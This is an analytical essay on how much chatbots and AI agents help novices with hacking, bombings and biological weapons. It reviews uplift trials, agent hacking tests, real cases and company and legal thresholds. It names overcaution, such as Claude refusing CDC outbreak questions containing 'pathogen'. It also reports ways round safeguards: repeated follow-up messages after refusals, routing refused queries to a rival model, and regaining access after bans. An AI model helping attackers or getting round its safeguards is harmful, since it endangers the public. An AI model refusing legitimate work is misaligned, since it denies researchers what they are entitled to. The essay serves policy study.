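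The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. RAND built three "attack chains", each a series of questions that took participants through an attack from start to finish. Participants had eight hours.

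In its summary of the trial, RAND says the control groups had no AI access but does not say whether they could search the web. If they could not, the trial would overstate what a chatbot adds to a search engine.

| Difference between people with and without AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate on the easiest chain | 18 percentage points higher | 5 percentage points higher |
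| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody succeeded in either group | Almost nobody succeeded in either group |

The differences in speed were not statistically significant, and generally neither were the differences in completion. As in the laboratory trial, almost everyone failed the hardest tasks, so those tasks could not have revealed a modest benefit.

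RAND's summary reports an 18-point gain on the easiest chain but omits the success rates, so the gain could be from 2% to 20% or from 60% to 78%. If half the participants were novices, each group had about 39 of them, and 18 points would be a difference of seven people. In groups of that size, a rise from 8 successes to 15 would not be statistically significant.

The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still. The 13-point difference between the two groups' gains would have a margin of error of around 30 points with groups of that size. Aguirre and colleagues call this evidence limited, but note that it fits other studies in which AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger performers.

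The speed figures cover only people who finished a challenge. If chatbots enabled some slower people to finish, their times would have raised the AI group's average, so the true time saving could be larger than the measured one.

### Getting started and getting refused

Chatbots helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think the chatbots gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step.

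A chatbot could help beginners a lot at the start of a long task but barely change how many of them finish. For example, if a task has five steps in sequence, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing it is 3.1%. Raising the first step's chance to 90% increases the completion rate to 5.6%, while raising all five to just 60% increases it to 7.8%.

The trial cannot separate skill from motivation, but the difference matters outside the trial. Participants had set aside eight hours for the challenges, whereas someone at home might give up after twenty minutes. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer with AI's help.

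The chatbots' most clearly documented failure was refusing to answer. Half of the people with AI received at least one refusal, and 40% of those who did, or one in five of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-up messages. As in RAND's 2024 exercise, refusals may therefore have reduced the measured uplift.

### Other trials with hackers

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller trial by Che, Poveda and colleagues at Scale AI and elsewhere, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, either with the internet alone or with code that language models had written. ("Script kiddie" is slang for an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's programs.) People with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and their group completed more steps on seven of the eight tasks.

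A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than a randomly chosen person without it, where 50% would mean no difference. Che and colleagues attribute this uncertainty to having only eight tasks to combine.

They also found that weaker performers gained the most. Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the best performers. Part of this may be regression to the mean, since people who do unusually badly on one set of tasks tend to do better on the next even without help. But the pattern agrees with RAND's, and a simple explanation is that someone who cannot program gains more from finished code than someone who could have written it.

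Competition results suggest the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day, 36-challenge contest run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. The company compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams were considerably more productive with AI, but less-skilled teams did worse with it.

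The teams chose whether to use AI, so the weaker teams that chose it may have differed from those that did not. They may also have struggled to direct an agent or to notice when it was going wrong. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) reports a similar weakness in a much earlier experiment. In June 2023, four people, three of whom had never programmed, tried hacking games with either ChatGPT or Google Search. ChatGPT helped novices produce working code and commands more quickly, but they were poorly equipped to spot its false answers. Four people are too few to measure uplift, though the car buyers who trusted a wrong figure had a similar problem.

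### Advising and doing

A chatbot gives advice, and the user carries it out. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act itself, such as by running a program and reading the result. The difference matters more in hacking than in biology because a hacking task takes place entirely on computers.

Suppose an office worker wants to combine fifty spreadsheets into one. A search engine may find a program that someone else wrote to do this, but it was written for different column names and stops with an error, so the worker has to understand the code well enough to change it. A chatbot can rewrite the program for these spreadsheets, but the worker still has to run it and copy any error message back into the conversation. With an agent, the worker only has to describe the result, and the agent can open the spreadsheets, write the program, run it, read any error and try again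 until it works.

Published hacking tools have also long taken skill to get working. Public databases and write-ups describe many known weaknesses, but Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that unskilled attackers could not exploit even these unless a better programmer had prepared the code. An AI agent can now write and run that code on request.

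An agent also doesn't lose information at the two points where people in the study of medical symptoms did, because it reads the error message directly and acts on its own conclusion. It can still be wrong, but a failed attempt on a computer often shows within seconds, whereas a novice in a laboratory may wait days for a result that doesn't show what went wrong.

### The same challenges with an agent

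In RAND's follow-up to the trial, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on the Claude Sonnet and Opus models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers made plain requests that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they intervened mostly to deal with programs that had frozen.

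Technical participants using chatbots had almost never solved the harder challenges within eight hours. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install the agent can now solve them. The models were sold to the public, so their ordinary safeguards evidently did not prevent this.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond the test, because the researchers operated the agent and no novices took part. A novice might not realise that the agent had stalled, or might have trouble installing it, although a chatbot can help with installation. In one case, a model built on progress another model had already made on the target system, which saved time and money. RAND presents this as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners have only partly repaired them. The head start also means that at least one result may overstate the model's ability.

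These reservations are small compared with the change. The trial is still good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not turn novices into competent hackers in a day. It is of little use for judging what a novice can do with a 2026 agent, because the user's skill limited the trial's results and now matters much less. Repeating the trial with agents and the same challenges might not be very informative either, since nearly everyone could succeed.

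Agents have continued to improve. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone by how long the tasks take human experts. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would grow about tenfold in the 16 months from August 2025, when the newest models in RAND's trial came out, to December 2026. AISI's previous estimate, a doubling every eight months, would give a fourfold increase.

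The strongest result so far comes from a simulated company network called Zero Energy, the hardest that AISI has built. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed every time. The first model to complete one of AISI's simulated company attacks, in April, faced a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger security, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in.

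Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also lists the test's limits: no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. The result therefore does not show that a member of the public could use the same model to break into a real company.

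AISI had no internet-only group, but one would probably have added little. People with technical backgrounds almost never solved RAND's harder challenges, which models weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol later solved. When a novice with a search engine has almost no chance of succeeding, the uplift is close to the model's own success rate, if the novice can get the model to cooperate. As recently as early 2024, DFRLab wrote that there was no evidence of language models completing several phases of an attack without human intervention.

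### Faster and cheaper, with familiar weaknesses

These changes have begun to appear in real attacks. On 24 November 2026, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attacks using AI agents that it had seen since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said the frameworks made attackers faster, more thorough and more persistent, at lower cost.

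But it also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agency's annual review makes a similar assessment. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change what attackers want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

AI assistance that is not novel can still provide uplift by saving time. A patient person planning a single biological attack gains little from saving a few hours, but a criminal hacker can use those hours to attack someone else. Suppose an attacker works 40 hours a week, spends eight hours on each target and succeeds against 1% of them, which gives one success every 20 weeks on average. If AI cuts the time to one hour per target and leaves the success rate at 1%, the attacker succeeds every two and a half weeks. In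 a trial that measured only the success rate per target, the risk ratio would be 1, even though the number of victims had risen eightfold.

Speed also makes old weaknesses more dangerous, because companies can no longer rely on nobody looking for them. Martin quotes the NCSC's example of a forgotten digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but can now be found by attackers in minutes.

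The NCSC's statement describes incidents and has no comparison group. It cannot show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI, or how many of the attackers were novices. The agency also described the AI-driven attacks as noisy and easy to detect, so they may be overrepresented among the incidents that organisations notice and report. It warned that future frameworks might be harder to detect.

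Defenders can also use AI, which exercises against passive systems do not test. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people who can detect an attack and respond to it. Such tests would cost more, and their results would depend partly on the defenders' skill.

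## What people with harmful aims asked chatbots

The NCSC's warning does not show what people would have done without AI, and neither do the published accounts of four other episodes, which involved explosives, poisons and biology. Two were bombings in the United States in 2025. Both attackers asked a chatbot about subjects they could probably have researched with a search engine. The other two were a newspaper investigation of ChatGPT users and cases that Anthropic found among its own users. Some of those users got more substantial help, but many of them may have had no harmful aim.

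### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion. The final police report listed six people injured, down from seven in early reports, according to The Black Vault's *Las Vegas Police Release Full Report on Cybertruck Explosion* (2025).

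Livelsberger asked ChatGPT 22 questions the day before he rented the truck, over about an hour according to TechSpot. Police said he asked about explosive targets, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, Fortune (2025) reported. For the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), a local reporter then asked ChatGPT the same questions. It answered 21 in depth and refused one, about setting off the explosive. The exchange took less than eight minutes. Chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days, so the reporter's test shows only roughly what Livelsberger saw.

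OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given "information already publicly available on the internet" and had also warned against harmful or illegal activities. Scripps News' *Investigators* quotes the full statement. Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University, agreed that Livelsberger could have found everything elsewhere. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought these were plainly the kind of answers a company would want its model to refuse to give.

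Maynard and Pierson could both be right, because Maynard was judging whether ChatGPT had added to what Livelsberger could do, and Pierson was judging whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI's policy prohibited using ChatGPT to develop or use weapons, so its safeguards failed even if ChatGPT's answers made no difference to the attack.

Searching would probably not have taken Livelsberger much longer. Search engine users in the car-buying experiment took 3.4 minutes per choice. At that rate, his 22 questions would have taken about an hour and a quarter, compared with the hour he spent on ChatGPT. His questions were different, but several were about laws and products on general sale, which are easy to search for.

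The published accounts describe Livelsberger's questions to ChatGPT but do not show which answers he used or what he already knew from the army. TechSpot's claim that ChatGPT was "instrumental in ensuring the explosion succeeded" therefore goes beyond the published evidence. More evidence may not emerge soon. According to Fox News' *Questions grow about soldier's Tesla Cybertruck attack*, the Pentagon classified the manifesto he left on his phone, and the federal government took over the investigation.

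### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, 25-year-old Guy Bartkus detonated a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. Prosecutors charged Daniel Park with sending him large quantities of a chemical that can be used to make explosives. According to the affidavit, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, Bartkus used an AI chat application to research how to make powerful explosions three days before Park came to stay in January, and the two men then spent part of the two-week visit "running experiments" in a garage.

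The Department of Justice does not name the application or describe its answers, so it is unclear whether the chatbot answered correctly, refused or made a mistake.

Bartkus also had other sources. ABC News' *Palm Springs bombing suspect appears to have posted bomb tests on YouTube* (2025) describes an archived channel, apparently his, with videos going back at least six years, several of which seemed to show tests of homemade explosives. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that investigators found handwritten explosives notes at Park's home. Park had begun buying the chemical in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

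The chatbot was therefore, at most, a late addition to a long-standing interest. Bartkus presumably asked about something he did not know, though, so a good answer might still have made the bomb more powerful. Advice after a failed test might have helped him more, but the published accounts mention only the questions he asked before Park's visit, almost four months before the attack.

The published evidence is not enough to trace any of the chatbot's answers to the bomb. Ding and colleagues report that investigators could not conclusively establish that the bomb contained the chemical Park had supplied. A trial might have revealed more, but no court tested the allegations against Park, who died in custody within weeks of his arrest, according to Scripps News' *Man charged with supplying chemicals to Palm Springs fertility clinic bomber dies* (2025).

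### The Wall Street Journal's investigation

On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. According to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), the Journal's sources included current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons, which cannot start an epidemic.

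Secondhand accounts differ on how many people got dangerous answers. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) implies that hundreds received "detailed, workable answers". According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, only some users got step-by-step guides, which OpenAI employees thought high school biology students could follow. The Decoder's account fits the passage Pearl quotes from the Journal, in which biology and terrorism experts reviewed the conversations and "judged some as deadly accurate".

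The experts reportedly assessed how accurate and helpful the answers were, but none of these accounts describes anyone checking what the same users could have found with a search engine. The accounts also do not show that a high school student could carry out the instructions. In the Active Site trial, few novices completed even the harmless core tasks.

The users' intentions are also mostly unknown. Some may have been curious or testing the safeguards. One case looks much more serious. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) reports that an unnamed chatbot gave a user detailed instructions for making a poison, and that the user then expressed a wish to kill their parents.

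OpenAI closed the accounts it had identified but reported none of the incidents to the authorities, according to The Decoder. US law did not require it to report them. OpenAI told the Journal that it refers cases to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. If the user who talked about killing their parents was using ChatGPT, its decision not to report the user is hard to reconcile with that policy, unless OpenAI had reason to think the remark was not serious.

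The Journal also reported that OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. Digi.no reports a similar problem at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had trouble using Claude to trace an outbreak on a cruise ship because Claude refused questions containing the word "pathogen".

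### Anthropic's five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of dual-use research in which working scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

| Subject of the research | What Claude did | Did the biology safeguards block it? |
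|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread better and evade immunity | Edited later research documents | They blocked the original grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped plan studies, analyse data and edit text | They kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | No |
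| Molecules from animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue and a system for designing new molecules | Mostly not |
| Redesigning toxins | Helped with the research and wrote progress reports | Mostly not |

Some details of these projects worried Anthropic more than their subjects did. The research on the mosquito-borne virus listed civilian scientists but was due to take place at a military institute. In the toxin project, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. Neither detail proves a weapons programme. Anthropic points out that thousands of scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed their work was basic or defensive research, so even a researcher's honest answer might not reveal a project's purpose.

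These scientists had little need of a chatbot to find basic facts. Some of the work Claude did for them was beyond a search engine, such as analysing data or drafting a grant application with a hypothesis, an experimental design and a statistical plan. Asking whether the information was already online therefore misses much of what Claude contributed. It would be better to compare what the scientists did using Claude with what they could have done using ordinary software and help from colleagues, but Anthropic had no such comparison.

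Anthropic estimated that Claude gave the bird flu researcher limited, mainly clerical help over several weeks and thousands of messages. This is an informed judgment by people who read the conversations, not a measurement of uplift. The hour spent drafting the smallpox-related application is more concrete evidence, but it doesn't show how long the scientist would have needed alone or whether the proposal was any good.

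Another comparison is with other companies' models. The request about the mosquito-borne virus came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer set it up to send questions that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. If that model worked equally well, Claude's refusals made little difference to what the scientists could do, even if AI as a whole helped them a great deal.

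Anthropic's biology filter let most of the venom and toxin research through by design. It is meant to keep novices from getting information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these users were trained scientists working on new compounds. Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot reliably detect intent in such work and that only vetted users should get the most advanced biological help.

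Anthropic calls the cases evidence of concerning state-linked research by people who evade its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Outsiders cannot check the details, because Anthropic withholds the names of the countries and institutions to protect the scientists. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) summarises the five cases without independently confirming them. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases to report. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

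### "Publicly available" as a defence

AI companies now commonly reply as OpenAI did after the Las Vegas explosion. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said the bots' advice reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks. Some company policies and laws use a similar idea as a test.

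The defence that information was already online is strongest when a person could easily have found and understood it, as with a state's fireworks law. It is weaker for specialist biology, where novices using only search did badly on hard questions even though much of the relevant knowledge was probably public. Anthropic itself has argued that a chatbot can help where the web does not, and a company that accepts this cannot dismiss a dangerous answer merely because its contents are online.

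Pearl similarly defends chatbots, using a case from Nigeria. Members of the armed group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, practised a lot and used the motorcycles in an attack. Pearl thinks a reputable book would probably have helped them just as much. That may be true, but it assumes they would have obtained the book, found the relevant chapter and understood it.

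OpenAI no longer seems to treat the public availability of information as a sufficient reason for ChatGPT to provide it. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of October 2026 OpenAI was tightening ChatGPT's limits on information about weapons and past mass attacks. The company also plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which would be most useful here if it counted refusals as well as failures.

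### Why cases cannot settle the comparison

Nobody can observe how Livelsberger or Bartkus would have planned the same attack without a chatbot, and investigators have no comparison group to use instead.

News reports about attackers who consulted a chatbot don't show how many attacks the chatbot added. Suppose there are ten such attackers in a year. The chatbot added no attacks if all ten would have carried out their attacks using web search instead, but it doubled the number if five of them would have given up.

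The cases that become public are also a biased selection. A person who gives up after a refusal does not make the news, so published cases overrepresent the failures of safeguards. Police and journalists also have less reason to mention a search engine than a chatbot, because everyone uses search engines. But someone who uses a model privately and never attacks anyone may leave no trace that a company or the police will find. These biases distort the public record in different directions, and nobody knows by how much.

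An attacker's search history and chat log could still make one explanation more likely. If the attacker had searched for a fact for days without finding it, the chatbot had supplied it, and the weapon depended on it, that would be good evidence of uplift. If the search history already contained the answer, the chatbot probably added little. None of the published accounts of the four episodes presents the two records side by side.

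### Refusing, watching and keeping records

A search engine can rank a dangerous page lower or remove it from the results, but the page usually stays online. Sites also tend to remove such material late. Bartkus's apparent explosives videos went back years, and YouTube closed the channels associated with him only after the bombing, according to ABC News.

Chatbot companies have more ways to intervene, because their systems compose each answer. They can train a model to refuse, but people can sometimes get round refusals, so companies also need to monitor use. They can scan conversations with automated filters, close accounts and alert the police. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigators following up leads from detection tools, outside partners and public sources. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

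People also reveal more to a chatbot than to a search engine. A person who wants tailored advice has to explain the project, and may describe failed attempts or send photographs. The user who reportedly talked of killing their parents would have had little reason to type that into a search engine. Someone who moves from searching to a monitored chatbot may therefore get better help but also run a greater risk of discovery, which the trials did not measure.

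Even when a company discovers a dangerous conversation, no one may act on it in time. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that after the Las Vegas explosion, Sheriff Kevin McMahill doubted that Livelsberger's questions could have raised a flag beforehand. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were finding some dangerous conversations, but they still had to decide which ones to report.

Deciding which users to report to the police is hard because real attackers are rare. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users would flag 90 planners and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of those flagged would be dangerous. Sending every name to the police would overwhelm them and expose many private conversations, so people have to review the flags first. According to Digi.no, Republican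 congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in May 2026 that would require AI companies to report evidence of dangerous threats.

Closing an account may only delay the person using it. The operator of the platform for life scientists regained access to Claude within days of Anthropic's bans, and the platform's users continued to access Claude through other services.

Using a chatbot or a search engine leaves a record. Police used Livelsberger's ChatGPT history to reconstruct his preparations, and prosecutors cited Bartkus's chat records. Investigators can use search histories the same way. Such records can prevent an attack only if someone reads them beforehand.

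When someone runs a downloadable model on a private computer, no company can scan the conversations or close the account, though the model may leave files for police to find. Pearl notes that people can also alter such models so that they no longer refuse requests, and worries that uncensored versions of the most capable 2026 models could be available in perhaps two years.

A consultant used Claude to design a system for monitoring phones in Mali. Anthropic banned the consultant's account. This ended Claude's help with the design but did not affect the system, which was already running on local models.

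## "Available elsewhere" as a test in company policies and law

Refusing a dangerous request achieves little if the person can get the same help from a website or another chatbot. AI companies and lawmakers therefore have to decide which alternatives count when they judge how dangerous a model is. OpenAI and Google compare their models with a world without modern AI, but they consider rival models when deciding how much protection a dangerous model needs. Laws in California and New York don't count information from a model if people can already find it in a similar form without AI.

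### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each set capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. The current biological and chemical thresholds are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the Gemini models, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Threshold | Who gets help | What the help makes possible | Compared with |
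|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Google, "CBRN uplift level 1" | People or groups with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Obtaining and using weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
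| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced teams | Developing and using a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

(CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

OpenAI's baseline year predates ChatGPT, so its comparison is roughly with search engines, papers and textbooks. Its more general rule is to track a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same harm with existing tools and without frontier AI, the most advanced models. The rule takes into account the scale of the harm, the cost of causing it and who could cause it. A hacking agent that exploits only familiar weaknesses could therefore create a net new danger by attacking far more targets.

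In May 2026, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with new laws. It puts a model in the lowest of three biological and chemical tiers if the model gives minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or only minor uplift. The middle tier repeats the 2021 comparison. One example of middle-tier help is accurate, detailed information that people outside the field could not easily get from websites or manuals, so public information can count as dangerous help if a novice would struggle to find it.

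However, the line between these tiers is unclear. OpenAI's examples for the lowest tier include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and troubleshooting of common failures. Its examples for the middle tier include "accurate and successful troubleshooting". Novices mostly run into common failures, so the same troubleshooting conversation could fit either tier.

Google's threshold depends on expected harm, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, expected deaths would rise from 10 to 20 a year. This measure accounts for both uplift and severity, but nobody knows the probabilities. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls the company's harm estimates "highly uncertain" because there is little historical and empirical data.

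Anthropic does not specify the baseline for "significantly help" in its threshold for non-novel weapons. In its published trials, the comparison group had only the internet, but the policy would allow a different comparison. Its threshold for novel weapons suggests a world with 2023 models as the baseline, so help that GPT-4 could already give would not count towards that threshold.

Even with a precise baseline, companies must judge what "meaningful" and "significantly" mean. The Active Site trial, which used a comparison close to OpenAI's 2021 one, found no clear uplift in the laboratory, but the online biology study found a large uplift on written questions. A company could cite either result. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledges that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. OpenAI has sometimes treated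 a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, which seems right when the evidence conflicts.

### How rival models affect the decision

Google and OpenAI leave modern AI out of the comparison when they decide whether a model is dangerous, but consider it when deciding how well to protect that model. Google takes into account what other public models can do and how well protected they are. It reasons that if similarly capable models have few protections, releasing another probably adds little risk.

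OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Anthropic's policy has moved towards this kind of reasoning. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not provide adequate protections. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

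Anthropic now has rules for "marginal risk analysis", the argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution to the total is small. Otherwise, a company could describe a dangerous situation as safe merely because its rivals were equally dangerous.

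### California, New York and the European Union

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law covers developers of very large models and puts extra duties on those with yearly revenues above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). The incident must involve one of several kinds of model behaviour, such as giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

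The definition excludes the risk from a model's answer when the same information is already "publicly accessible" elsewhere, in a form "substantially similar" to the answer, as long as the other source is not itself a foundation model. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data, such as the language models behind chatbots. A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion merely because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

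The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, lists the exclusion among changes made to address opponents' concerns. Other changes included dropping a requirement for independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53 requires the larger developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and all covered developers to report critical safety incidents. It does not forbid a chatbot from giving any particular answer. The law's duties refer to catastrophic risk, so the exclusion for publicly available information narrows them. If an attacker killed 60 people and a chatbot's only contribution was to repeat a public page almost word for word, the developer could argue that this was not a catastrophic risk and that it need not report the attack as one that had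 materialized.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The original version, signed in December 2025, used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, includes California's exclusion for public information (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

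New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also gives its financial regulator broad power to make rules under the law, which California did not give its own agency. The New York regulator might therefore be able to clarify what "substantially similar" means without waiting for a court case.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models takes another approach, at least as OpenAI describes it. OpenAI's governance framework, which is also its public summary of how it follows the code, covers the risk that a model enables CBRN attacks, "such as by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and lists no exclusion for public information. Under this wording, a model could add risk just by making public facts easier to use. Anyone applying it still has to decide how high the barriers were before,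 and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

OpenAI's test and California's exclusion can give different results for the same model. OpenAI measures what a novice can do with the model's help, while California's exclusion depends on where else the information can be found. A model could help novices a great deal using only facts that were already online.

### A copied page and advice on a failed attempt

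Two hypothetical chatbot answers show how much depends on California's wording. In the first, a user asks about a toxic substance, and the chatbot repeats an encyclopedia article with a few words changed. The exclusion clearly applies because anyone can read the article, its form is almost identical to the answer's, and its source is not a foundation model.

Suppose the user describes a failed attempt to make the substance. The chatbot compares the description with facts from six published papers, identifies the likely mistake and suggests what to change. The facts in the papers are all public, but no page explains what went wrong in this user's attempt.

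A developer could apply the exclusion to each fact separately, which would exclude the whole answer. A regulator could instead compare the complete answer with what is online and find nothing in a similar form. The second reading seems better. The exclusion applies only if the information is available in a similar form, and six papers that a novice cannot connect are not similar in form to a diagnosis. The main definition also covers "assistance", while the exclusion mentions only "information". Applying the exclusion to each fact would remove much of the expert help that the definition was meant to cover.

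The developer would still have an argument, because the law does not define "publicly accessible" or "substantially similar". A general summary of the same six papers would be harder to classify than the diagnosis, because a review article might already contain something similar. The law also leaves unclear whether a page counts as accessible if it is behind a paywall, in another language or so obscure that only a specialist would find it.

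AI-written web pages complicate this test. An AI summary above a list of search results comes from a foundation model, so it does not count as an outside source. But if someone posts a chatbot's answer on an ordinary website, a developer might argue that the website is now an outside source, and that the same answer from a later model should therefore be excluded. A regulator could prevent this by checking whether a person or a model wrote the page, but that is often impossible to tell.

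### The case for counting only added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made an influential case for this kind of comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that policy on models that anyone can download should depend on marginal risk, meaning the risk these models add beyond existing technology, such as search engines and models that companies keep under their own control.

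To assess how much risk open models add, Kapoor and colleagues proposed identifying the threat, then working out the risk and the defences that already exist without those models. Researchers would then look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this approach to earlier research on misuse, including bioweapons and cyberattacks, and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added.

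The principle is sound because restricting a model is useful only if it prevents some harm. If a person could easily do the same thing with a library book, a refusal mainly inconveniences legitimate users, such as the public health researchers whose questions Claude refused. But the finding of insufficient evidence does not show that the added risk was low, which is how people mistakenly read RAND's 2024 result.

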